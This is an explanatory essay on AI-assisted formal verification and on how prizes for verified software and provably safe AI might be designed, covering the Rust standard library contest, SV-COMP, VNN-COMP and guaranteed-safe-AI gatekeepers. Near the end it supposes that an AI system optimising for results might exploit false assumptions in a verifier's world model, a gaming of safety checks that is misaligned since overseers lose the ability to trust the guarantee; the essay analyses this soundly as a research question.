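AI Engineer (2026) reports that the conversion took about a week and produced 32,000 lines of proof. At seL4's rate of 200,000 lines in 11 person-years, one person would need about 21 months to write that many. Line counts are a poor measure of work, and de Moura calls the human guidance "minimal" but doesn't give hours. Even if this comparison is off by a factor of ten, the time saved would be large.

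These are the main AI-assisted proofs with some record of the human effort:

| Project | Result | Human effort |
|---|---|---|
| zlib in Lean | 32,000 lines of proof | "Minimal" guidance over about a week |
| ML-DSA assembly routines | Proofs in HOL Light | One engineer, about three weeks |
| Prime Number Theorem | 25,000 lines of Lean | One mathematician, three weeks |
| SymCrypt | Proofs for ML-KEM and SHA-3 | Specialists and AI agents; time not published |

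The Prime Number Theorem, which describes how common prime numbers are, allows a rough comparison between an earlier formal proof and a later one. De Moura reports that the earlier proof took dozens of contributors more than a year. That work may have made the later proof easier, and mathematicians had long agreed on the theorem's statement.

Microsoft's leaderboard for Verus gives AI systems a similar advantage, because its tasks come from projects that people had already specified and verified. A high score would show that a system can fill in proofs, but it would be much weaker evidence that the system can work out what a new program should guarantee.

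The zlib theorem covers only data below one gibibyte. This limit came from the way the AI built the proof, and de Moura thinks a human engineer would probably remove it. AI Engineer points out that the plain-language requirement has no such limit. The theorem also does not cover corrupted files or files that another program compressed, although a decompressor has to handle both.

A useless program could satisfy the theorem too:

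```
compress(data, level) = data
decompress(data)      = data
```

This pair always returns the original data but never saves any space. The AI's version does save space, but the main theorem doesn't show that. The assurance comes from the library's tests, which the AI's version passes, and from people's knowledge of the real compression format, which it implements.

In February 2026, a faster version of the Lean code was still in development. De Moura doesn't report that anyone outside the project had shipped the code, so it doesn't yet count as adopted. Microsoft's ML-KEM code is closer to adoption, but the team that used AI there already had verification experts.

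### Would cheap proofs make verification ordinary?

Kleppmann predicts that AI will make formal verification mainstream. He argues that for most systems today, bugs are expected to cost less than proving their absence would, and that AI will reverse this. He also expects AI to increase demand for verification, because people can't carefully review all the code it produces. A programmer could state what the code must do, let an AI system write both the code and the proof, and would not have to read either.

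De Moura makes a similar case and adds that verification could speed up development. A company that now spends months testing code for new hardware might finish in hours if the code came with a proof. He wants to rebuild cryptography, databases, compilers and other basic software with proofs, so that everyone can reuse the verified parts.

Kleppmann and de Moura both accept that people would still have to decide what to prove. Kleppmann thinks deciding that is much easier than writing a proof by hand. De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification, then having an AI write a fast one and prove that the two are equivalent.

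How much this changes depends on where a project's costs lie. Here are two invented projects, in thousands of dollars:

| | Message parser | Billing system |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that a proof would prevent | 100 | 100 |
| Writing and checking the specification | 10 | 150 |
| Proof and upkeep by hand | 200 | 200 |
| Proof and upkeep with AI | 10 | 10 |
| **Total by hand** | **210** | **350** |
| **Total with AI** | **20** | **160** |

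Neither project is worth verifying by hand. AI makes the parser worth verifying, but verifying the billing system would still cost more than it saves, even if the proof were free.

Amazon's authorization engine shows that this can happen. The specification, implementation and proofs together took a third of the effort, so the project would have saved less than a third even if the proofs had taken no effort at all. AI might also have shortened the testing and the translation into Java, but that saving would not come from making proofs easier.

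The same project partly supports de Moura's suggestion. Its specification of asterisk matching was far shorter than the fast version, but every kind of mismatch with the old engine came from the specification. A company that asks AI for an entirely new program has no old system to test against for such mistakes.

De Moura argues that trying to prove a property exposes wrong assumptions. This works when the specification requires something the code doesn't do, because the proof then fails, but not when the specification requires too little, as with the compressor that saves no space. Making proofs easier would let companies find the first kind of mistake sooner, but wouldn't help them find the second.

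### When nobody can write the specification

Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* takes the objection further by questioning whether anyone could write a complete and consistent specification for a web browser or a word processor. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels suit proof because each has a clear boundary, a fairly simple mathematical description and users who agree on what it should do. Most of the famous verified programs belong to one of these groups.

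PDF, the common document format, has been hard to formalise even though it has a published standard and many working programs. Galois spent several years trying, working with the PDF Association and using a language designed for the purpose. In a large collection of files, some clearly followed the standard and others were clearly malicious, but the researchers could not classify the majority as good or bad.

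The reason is partly commercial. People blame the PDF reader when a file won't open, so each reader tries to repair files that break the standard, and they do so in different ways. The resulting specification matched neither what readers actually do nor an agreed view of what they should do. A faster way to write proofs would not have settled that disagreement.

Clients cause similar trouble. When Galois asks for a specification, it may receive two slides or a 7,000-page document. If the system then breaks a stated rule, the client may reply that the rule doesn't matter or changed six months ago. Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) disputes a related belief, held by people who generate programs from written specifications, that such documents are simpler than the code. The specification is plainly simpler for asterisk matching, but it may not be for a billing system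 full of exceptions.

This objection is weaker for partial specifications. A company doesn't have to define everything a browser should do to prove that one component never reads memory it shouldn't. Most of Amazon's CBMC proofs and all of Microsoft's driver rules were limited in this way and still found real defects. AI could make such proofs common in ordinary software long before anyone can specify whole applications.

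The evidence so far fits Galois's forecast better than Kleppmann's. Galois expects that if proofs become easy to produce, engineers will quickly verify compilers and microkernels and then get stuck. The documented AI projects have dealt with a compression format, cryptographic standards and established mathematics. But Kleppmann's forecast concerns the next few years, so it's too early to reject it.

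Lean's own figures also don't show whether AI is leading more firms to use formal methods. De Moura reported over 200,000 users in February 2026, and by June the Lean project counted more than 250,000 installations. Those figures include mathematicians and students, and most of the industrial users the project names, including AWS, Google, Microsoft and Galois, already had experts in formal methods. A better sign of change would be a company without such experts keeping AI-written proofs passing for a year while making ordinary changes to its code.

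## What would a prize for provable safety buy?

A charity, company or government that wants more verified software could offer a prize for it. Sponsors have already tried several kinds of prize, and one of the best documented is a contest to verify Rust's standard library.

### Rewards for verifying Rust's standard library

Rust programmers can mark code as `unsafe` to do things the compiler can't check, such as reading memory through a raw pointer. In *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, Cook, Delmas and colleagues count about 34,000 functions in the library that most Rust programs use. About 7,500 of them are unsafe, and another 3,000 look safe to callers but contain unsafe code.

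Amazon launched the contest in November 2024 with the Rust Foundation, a non-profit organisation that supports the language. Each challenge lists the functions to verify, the assumptions entrants may make, the criteria for success and a reward. The contest's rulebook, Verify Rust Standard Library, sets these main conditions:

- entrants use a tool that the contest's committee has accepted;
- the proofs run automatically;
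- the entry doesn't change how the library behaves, unless Rust itself adopts the change;
- at least two committee members approve the entry.

The committee has accepted four tools: Kani, ESBMC, VeriFast and Flux. It is considering four more, including Verus. Rewards range from $5,000 to $25,000, depending on how hard the committee expects a challenge to be.

Entrants had solved 9 of the 27 challenges by October 2025, according to *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort to Verify the Rust Standard Library* (Le Blanc and Lam, 2025). Le Blanc and Lam had solved one of the nine themselves.

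| Solved challenge | Method | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reinterpreting data as another type (`transmute`) | Kani | $10,000 |
| Linked lists | VeriFast | $5,000 |
| Growable memory buffers | VeriFast | $10,000 |
| Instructions that process several numbers at once (SIMD) | Random testing | $20,000 |
| Five others, mostly about numbers and pointers | Kani | Not yet set |

The rewards for the other 18 challenges came to $220,000, and the organisers have since added two more. Michael Tautschnig of AWS was due to announce the latest winners in a talk on 10 September (RustConf, 2026), so the number solved has probably risen. Shortly before the talk, the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026) reported that nobody had solved the two challenges about code that several threads run at once.

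SV-COMP scores would have been a poor guide to which tool entrants would use to win these rewards. ESBMC came fourth overall in SV-COMP 2026, with more than twice the points of CBMC, the engine behind Kani. Yet by October 2025 entrants had solved six Rust challenges with Kani and none with ESBMC. Kani had advantages unrelated to its engine, since it was the first tool the committee accepted and Amazon's staff develop it.

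### When do the proofs run?

Every proposed change to the contest's code triggers all the proofs. However, that code is a periodically updated copy of the Rust library. If a Rust developer breaks a verified function in the official library, the proofs can't expose the mistake until the organisers next update the copy. Rust ships a new version every six weeks, so the mistake may reach users first.

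In June 2025, Amazon said it was integrating verification into the Rust standard library's release process, according to *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Open Source Summit North America, 2025). The 2026 paper by Cook and colleagues still describes a separate copy of the library.

The linked-list proof shows what it takes to keep a proof connected to code that other people maintain. VeriFast is a deductive verifier that uses separation logic, the logic behind Infer. It needs small changes to the Rust code, so the contest runs three checks:

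1. VeriFast proves the annotated version safe.
2. A second check proves that the annotated version allows everything the original code can do.
3. A text comparison confirms that the original still matches Rust's own file.

If Rust's developers edit the file, the third check fails and somebody has to repair the proof. The contest pays when an entrant completes the challenge, so the reward gives nobody a reason to make later repairs.

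### What the Rust contest produced

In the first fifteen months, contributors wrote 725 Kani harnesses and more than 50 VeriFast proofs by hand. Growth levelled off around October 2025, when most of the library was still unverified. Amazon's Kani team then built Autoharness, which generates a harness for each function it can handle and calls the function with arbitrary inputs. It produced 16,748 harnesses, of which 11,970 passed.

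The passes differ in how much they establish, and proofs against a contract are the strongest.

| Type of function | Passed with a contract | Passed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 184 | 622 |
| Safe, but with unsafe code inside | 44 | 926 |
| Other safe functions | 67 | 10,127 |

About 85 per cent of the passes are in the last row. Cook and colleagues consider these proofs valuable because Kani follows each call into any unsafe code it reaches. But many of these functions may never reach unsafe code, in which case the compiler has already ruled out most of the errors.

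The 622 unsafe functions without contracts are harder to interpret. Kani found no error for any input, although programmers had marked them as dangerous. Some may be harmless in every way that Kani checks, while others may be dangerous in ways it doesn't check, such as breaking Rust's rules about two pointers to the same data. Cook and colleagues treat these functions as candidates for human review.

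Counting 694 handwritten harnesses, the contest has verified 989 functions against contracts, about 3 per cent of the library. Autoharness skipped 9,635 functions because they are generic, meaning they work on many types of data, and Kani can check only one type at a time.

Most of the passes therefore came from a tool that Amazon employees wrote, not from people competing for rewards. Outside entrants contributed mainly by bringing in other methods. The linked-list proof, for example, covers lists of any length, which is hard to do with bounded model checking. The early proofs also helped persuade Rust's language team to accept contracts as an experimental feature, so the contest may help people who never enter it.

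The work has not uncovered any previously unknown memory-safety vulnerability, but it did lead to fixes for wrong comments, missing `unsafe` markings, a documentation error and incorrect results from a SIMD operation. The SIMD problem was found in the challenge that entrants solved with random testing.

Cook and colleagues take the lack of vulnerabilities as evidence that Rust's existing tests work well. Le Blanc and Lam agree that this is possible, but warn that people who set out to prove code correct may be less likely to find bugs. Either way, a sponsor who pays for proofs of heavily tested code should expect them to provide a stronger guarantee but uncover few bugs.

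The rewards also leave out much of the cost. Nine Amazon employees had done 627 reviews of proposed changes by October 2025, including 231 by one person. Agreements with outside institutions took months to finalise. A sponsor without verification experts would have to hire reviewers or risk paying for weak proofs.

### Prizes for the best score

At SV-COMP 2026, Huawei provided prizes of €3,000, €1,500 and €500 for the top three eligible tools on its 66 tasks, according to Beyer and Strejček. The winners were Goblint, CPAchecker and UGemCutter, in that order. Tools were ineligible if they had a Huawei employee on the team, had no active team or mainly combined other verifiers.

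A prize awarded by rank is paid even if no tool does well. CPAchecker scored 3 points and UGemCutter scored 1, and each received €500 per point, compared with about €88 per point for Goblint. Huawei could have set a minimum score or paid for each solved task that tools had previously failed to solve. But the prizes were small, and they may have been worthwhile if they led researchers to study the kind of code Huawei cares about.

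Judges choose the winners at VerifyThis, where Amazon and the trading firm Jane Street sponsor the prizes. VerifyThis' *Latest Awards* (2026) lists a prize for the most impressive use of AI, which went to Nicolas Klose's NaginAI. A judged prize can reward an elegant specification, but it doesn't require anyone to use the program afterwards.

Companies also use contests to find users for their own tools. Certora (2025) describes two contests in which entrants used its verifier on smart contracts, programs that control digital assets. The prizes totalled 40,000 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Certora says the contests introduced developers on that platform to formal verification, but this doesn't show that they kept using it.

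### Competitions with users waiting

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run more influential competitions without offering prize money. In 1997, it invited cryptographers to design a replacement for DES, an ageing cipher. Fifteen designs entered the first round, and researchers spent the next few years looking for weaknesses in them. NIST chose Rijndael in 2000 and published it as the AES standard in 2001. A similar process that began in 2016 led to the ML-KEM standard in 2024.

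The winners of NIST's contests could expect users from the start. US government agencies have to use approved algorithms for many purposes, so their suppliers had a reason to implement whatever NIST chose. No similar requirement creates users for verifiers that win contests.

NIST's process also rewarded people for showing that a rival's design was unsafe. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate that had just reached the fourth round of the post-quantum competition. Their attack took about an hour on a single processor core. Years of public analysis had missed the weakness, but the attack came before NIST had standardized SIKE.

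These competitions chose algorithms, so developers still had to write correct code for AES and ML-KEM. The defects in libcrux show that a good standard doesn't prevent bad implementations. A software prize would have to attract users to a particular implementation and keep it correct as it changed.

### Paying for speed on published tasks

A prize for speed would probably produce faster solvers, and some of the improvements would spread to others, as Kissat's winning techniques spread to CaDiCaL. The sponsor shouldn't expect companies to adopt the winner itself, since UAutomizer won SV-COMP without being able to read Intel's firmware.

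Entrants could win such a prize by tuning their tools to the published tasks. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 tasks come from the same program generator and contain the same unusual loop. A team that adds a special rule for that loop might solve 40 more tasks and win, even if no company's code contains a similar loop.

Secret tasks make this harder. A company could go further and run the entries on its own code, with the time limit it uses in production. Amazon did something similar when it compared CVC4 and cvc5 on its Zelkova queries, and it found timeouts that a total score could have hidden.

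### Paying for a proof about fixed code

The Rust contest shows that modest rewards can attract skilled people to prove things about existing code. Students and staff at several universities solved challenges there. But an entrant can satisfy the proof checker without showing much, as this example adapted from the Verify Rust Standard Library rulebook shows:

```rust
fn difference(a: i32, b: i32) -> i32 {
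    if a > b { a - b } else { b - a }
}

#[kani::proof]
fn harness() {
    let a: i32 = kani::any();          // any value
    let b: i32 = kani::any();          // any value
    kani::assume(a >= 0 && b >= 0);    // added by the entrant
    assert!(difference(a, b) >= 0);
}
```

Without the assumption, Kani reports an overflow. If `a` is 2,000,000,000 and `b` is −2,000,000,000, the difference is too large for a 32-bit integer. With the assumption, the difference always fits and the proof succeeds, but the proof no longer covers negative numbers. Under the rulebook, reviewers should watch for conditions that restrict the inputs too much, and a person has to judge whether this one is reasonable.

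Entrants can also choose the easiest functions. To win the `transmute` reward, they had to verify only 35 of 47 listed functions. This sensibly allows for code that current tools can't handle, but the 12 functions they leave out may be the most likely to contain errors.

Le Blanc and Lam, who won that reward, found that 67 per cent of the functions that call `transmute` directly were trivially safe. One of them treats a piece of text as a list of bytes. Any pattern of bits is a valid byte, so there's nothing to prove about safety. A prize that paid the same amount for each function would make such proofs the most profitable.

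### Paying for a good specification

Companies often find it harder to decide what to prove than to prove it, so a prize for specifications could buy something they lack. The SIMD challenge came close to such a prize, because it required tested contracts for at least 100 SIMD instructions. Programmers use these instructions to speed up cryptography, but each verification project tends to write its own description of what they do.

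A team from Cryspen, the company behind libcrux, won with models of 565 instructions. The team ran the models and the real instructions on random inputs, compared the results, and found two bugs in Rust's library. Cook and colleagues stress that the models have been tested but not proved correct, so they could still be wrong in untested cases.

Cryspen had also proposed the challenge, which could look like a conflict of interest, but this meant the specifications had a likely user, because libcrux relies on SIMD instructions. Amazon's reviewers still had to decide whether the entry met the criteria.

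An entrant could win a specification prize with a specification too weak to be useful. For example, the original specification of `midpoint` accepts a function that always returns `low`. A stronger specification also requires that the result's distances from the two ends differ by at most 1.

The sponsor could compare the two specifications by testing them against faulty programs:

| Faulty version | Weak specification | Strong specification |
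|---|---|---|
| Returns `low` | Accepts | Rejects |
| Returns `high` | Accepts | Rejects |
| Goes a quarter of the way | Accepts | Rejects |
| Overflows on large inputs | Rejects | Rejects |

Testing specifications against faulty programs extends the advice from Fonseca and colleagues to run a verifier on programs that should fail. The sponsor would have to keep the faulty programs secret, or entrants could write specifications that reject those programs and little else. Experts would also have to check that each specification accepts every correct program, since one that rejects everything would get a perfect score.

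### Paying for a component that stays in use

A verified component that maintainers merge and keep up to date is the prize target closest to what users need. The record suggests that small components with stable specifications have the best chance of being merged and maintained. HACL\*, mlkem-native and EverParse are examples, and users could adopt them without becoming proof experts.

Even with this target, a team could win without adding much assurance. It could choose a component that hardly anyone uses, or persuade a maintainer to include the verified version only as a fallback, as Python does with HACL\*'s HMAC code. It could also skip its slowest proofs, as libcrux did.

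The prize rules would therefore need to require that the released program run the verified code by default and that every release pass the full proofs. They should also require the contract to stay at least as strong as it was when the team won. Otherwise, the team could respond to a broken proof by deleting the property that failed.

### One prize under two payment rules

Suppose a sponsor offers $1 million for a verified image decoder, a program that reads image files from untrusted sources. The sponsor could pay the full amount for the first valid proof or spread it over several stages. The figures below are invented and are in thousands of dollars.

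| Stage | Team's cost | Payment for proof only | Payment in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove the published version | 300 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Get the maintainers to ship it | 150 | 0 | 300 |
| Keep the proofs passing for three years | 300 | 0 | 450 |
| **Total** | **750** | **1,000** | **1,000** |

Under the first rule, a team makes $700,000 if it stops after the proof but only $250,000 if it continues to the end, so it has a strong financial reason to stop. The sponsor then gets a proof about a version that may soon be out of date.

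With staged payments, a team that stops after the proof loses $50,000, while one that completes all three stages makes $250,000. The sponsor also pays far less if nobody uses the decoder.

But fewer teams may enter. If the maintainers refuse the code after the team has done the integration work, the team has spent $450,000 and received $250,000. Let q be the chance that the maintainers accept. The expected profit is then

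250q − 200(1 − q) = 450q − 200

in thousands of dollars, which is positive only if q is above 44 per cent. Teams that doubt whether anyone will merge their work should stay away.

The sponsor can raise q by getting the maintainers to agree in advance on the interface, the required speed and the conditions for merging. This would give entrants something like the waiting users that NIST's winners had. The sponsor might also have to pay the maintainers, because they would do some of the review.

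Staged payments suit established companies better than students, who may graduate before the last payment. A sponsor could let one team win the proof stage and another take over the upkeep. It could also pay outsiders who find errors in the specification or the unverified code around the decoder, since the prize otherwise gives the winning team little reason to look for such errors.

### Proving the software around an AI system

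A prize for "provably safe AI" could reward proofs about the ordinary software an AI system runs on, the neural network itself, or the system's effects on the world. Current methods can prove much more about the software than about the network or its effects.

AI companies use hypervisors, access controls and cryptographic libraries to protect their models and limit what the models can reach. The methods Amazon and Microsoft use apply to this software without any new theory of AI. A proof about access control could show that a model can't read a protected file, but not that it will make good use of the files it is allowed to read.

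Bradley and Sastry (2025) propose a much broader effort in *The Great Refactor*, published by the think tank Institute for Progress. They want to use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust by 2030. Most of the added assurance would come from Rust's compiler, without a separate proof for each program.

A direct Rust translation of the faulty `midpoint` function could still overflow and return a negative number. If a C program used that number as a position in a list, it could read memory far outside the list. Safe Rust would check the position and stop the program. The translation would therefore remove a possible security hole, but the search still wouldn't work.

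The translated code would also depend on Rust's standard library and its thousands of unsafe functions, so proofs from the Rust contest could make the larger project safer. A prize for the translation should not pay by the line, because entrants would favour long, simple programs over the short pieces of code that attackers target. Maintainers would also have to accept the new code, and AI can produce it much faster than they can review it.

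### Proving properties of a neural network

Researchers have held a competition for neural-network verifiers, VNN-COMP, every year since 2020. A common task is to prove that small changes to an image can't change how a network classifies it. If x is the original image and ε the largest permitted change to any pixel, the property is

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i,  class(x′) = class(x)

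The verifier has to cover infinitely many images, so it calculates bounds on what each part of the network can output. Many networks use the function ReLU(z), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider a tiny network with one input:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),  where −1 ≤ x ≤ 1

Suppose we want to prove that y is at most 1.5. Each ReLU can return anything from 0 to 1, so adding the separate bounds shows only that y is at most 2. The verifier can then split the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second term is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is below 0, the first term is 0 and y is again at most 1, so the property holds in both cases.

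Splitting n undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2025, calculates tighter bounds so it can settle many cases without splitting them further. This has let verifiers handle far larger networks than a direct search could.

The competition's networks range from aircraft collision-avoidance controllers with 300 hidden neurons to VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Companies rarely publish the size of their most advanced models, but DeepSeek-V3, an openly available language model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, nearly 5,000 times as many as VGG16.

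Large language models differ from the networks in VNN-COMP in the properties to be proved as well as in size. Properties in VNN-COMP can define exactly which pixels may change and which answer must stay the same. Nobody has a comparable formula for "doesn't help a user build a weapon". A prize for verifying larger networks could produce better verifiers, but a team could win it by proving that tiny numerical changes to a huge language model's input barely change its output, even if that output is harmful.

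### Proving that an AI system's effects are safe

The most ambitious proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), describes a system with three parts. A world model predicts how actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI system's behaviour meets the specification according to the world model. This doesn't require a complete proof about the network, and the result can be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a claim that harm is impossible.

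A battery charger gives a simple example. Suppose that an AI system chooses the charging current I, and the battery must stay at or below 60°C. Engineers don't know exactly how fast it heats up, but they believe its next temperature is

T + kI²,  where k is between 0.015 and 0.025

The battery is now at 50°C. A current of 20 gives at most 50 + 0.025 × 400 = 60°C, so the verifier permits it. A current of 25 could give 65.6°C, so the verifier rejects it and a simple backup controller takes over. A current of 25 would also have been safe at the lowest value of k, so the system gives up some performance because of uncertainty about k.

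This design works even if nobody understands how the AI system chose the current, because the verifier needs to check only the proposed action. Dalrymple went on to lead Safeguarded AI, a programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched in 2024 with £59 million. The programme originally planned to build AI "gatekeepers" of this kind for areas such as energy and telecommunications. Unlike a prize, such a programme pays researchers before they have a result, which matters when the necessary tools don't exist yet.

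Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such guarantees will not extend to the threats people fear most, mainly because proofs are about symbols, while the harm happens in the physical world. In the battery example, a damaged cell might heat up faster than the model allows, or a faulty sensor might report 50°C when the battery is already at 58°C. The battery could then overheat even though the proof is still valid.

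For a battery, engineers can measure these problems and add a safety margin. Dickson doubts that anyone can do the same for an engineered virus or an AI system that manipulates people. Researchers would need an accurate model of complicated biology or human behaviour, and detailed measurements of its starting state. He also argues that physical guarantees would need continual inspection, because a valid certificate doesn't rule out later changes to the machine.

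Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee holds only relative to its world model, but they argue that the model can include uncertainty and err on the side of caution, as the battery model does. It only has to put a reliable limit on the harm, not predict everything. They also point out that testing can't cover every situation an AI system may meet. A written model at least lets people see and criticize its assumptions.

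These replies work well for narrow systems, but they don't remove the main difficulty. Let ε be the proven limit on the probability of harm if the model is adequate, and δ the probability that it leaves out something important. The overall probability of harm is then at most

ε + δ

If the proof gives ε = 0.000001 but there is a 1 per cent chance, δ, that the model is inadequate, the overall limit is still slightly above 1 per cent. Making ε a thousand times smaller would hardly change that limit. Engineers can reduce δ for a battery with experiments, but nobody has shown how to estimate δ for an AI system that acts freely among people, let alone make it small.

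Chapar's false assumption about its network shows that this can happen even in a small and well-understood system. A model of a hospital or an economy would contain many more assumptions, and an AI system looking for the best result might choose actions that exploit the false ones.

A sponsor could still run a useful prize for a system like the battery charger. Entrants would submit the world model as well as the proof. The sponsor would hold back part of the money until independent engineers had tested the model on batteries no entrant had seen, including old and damaged ones. If a battery heated up faster than the model allowed, the entrant would lose that money, even if every step of the proof was correct.
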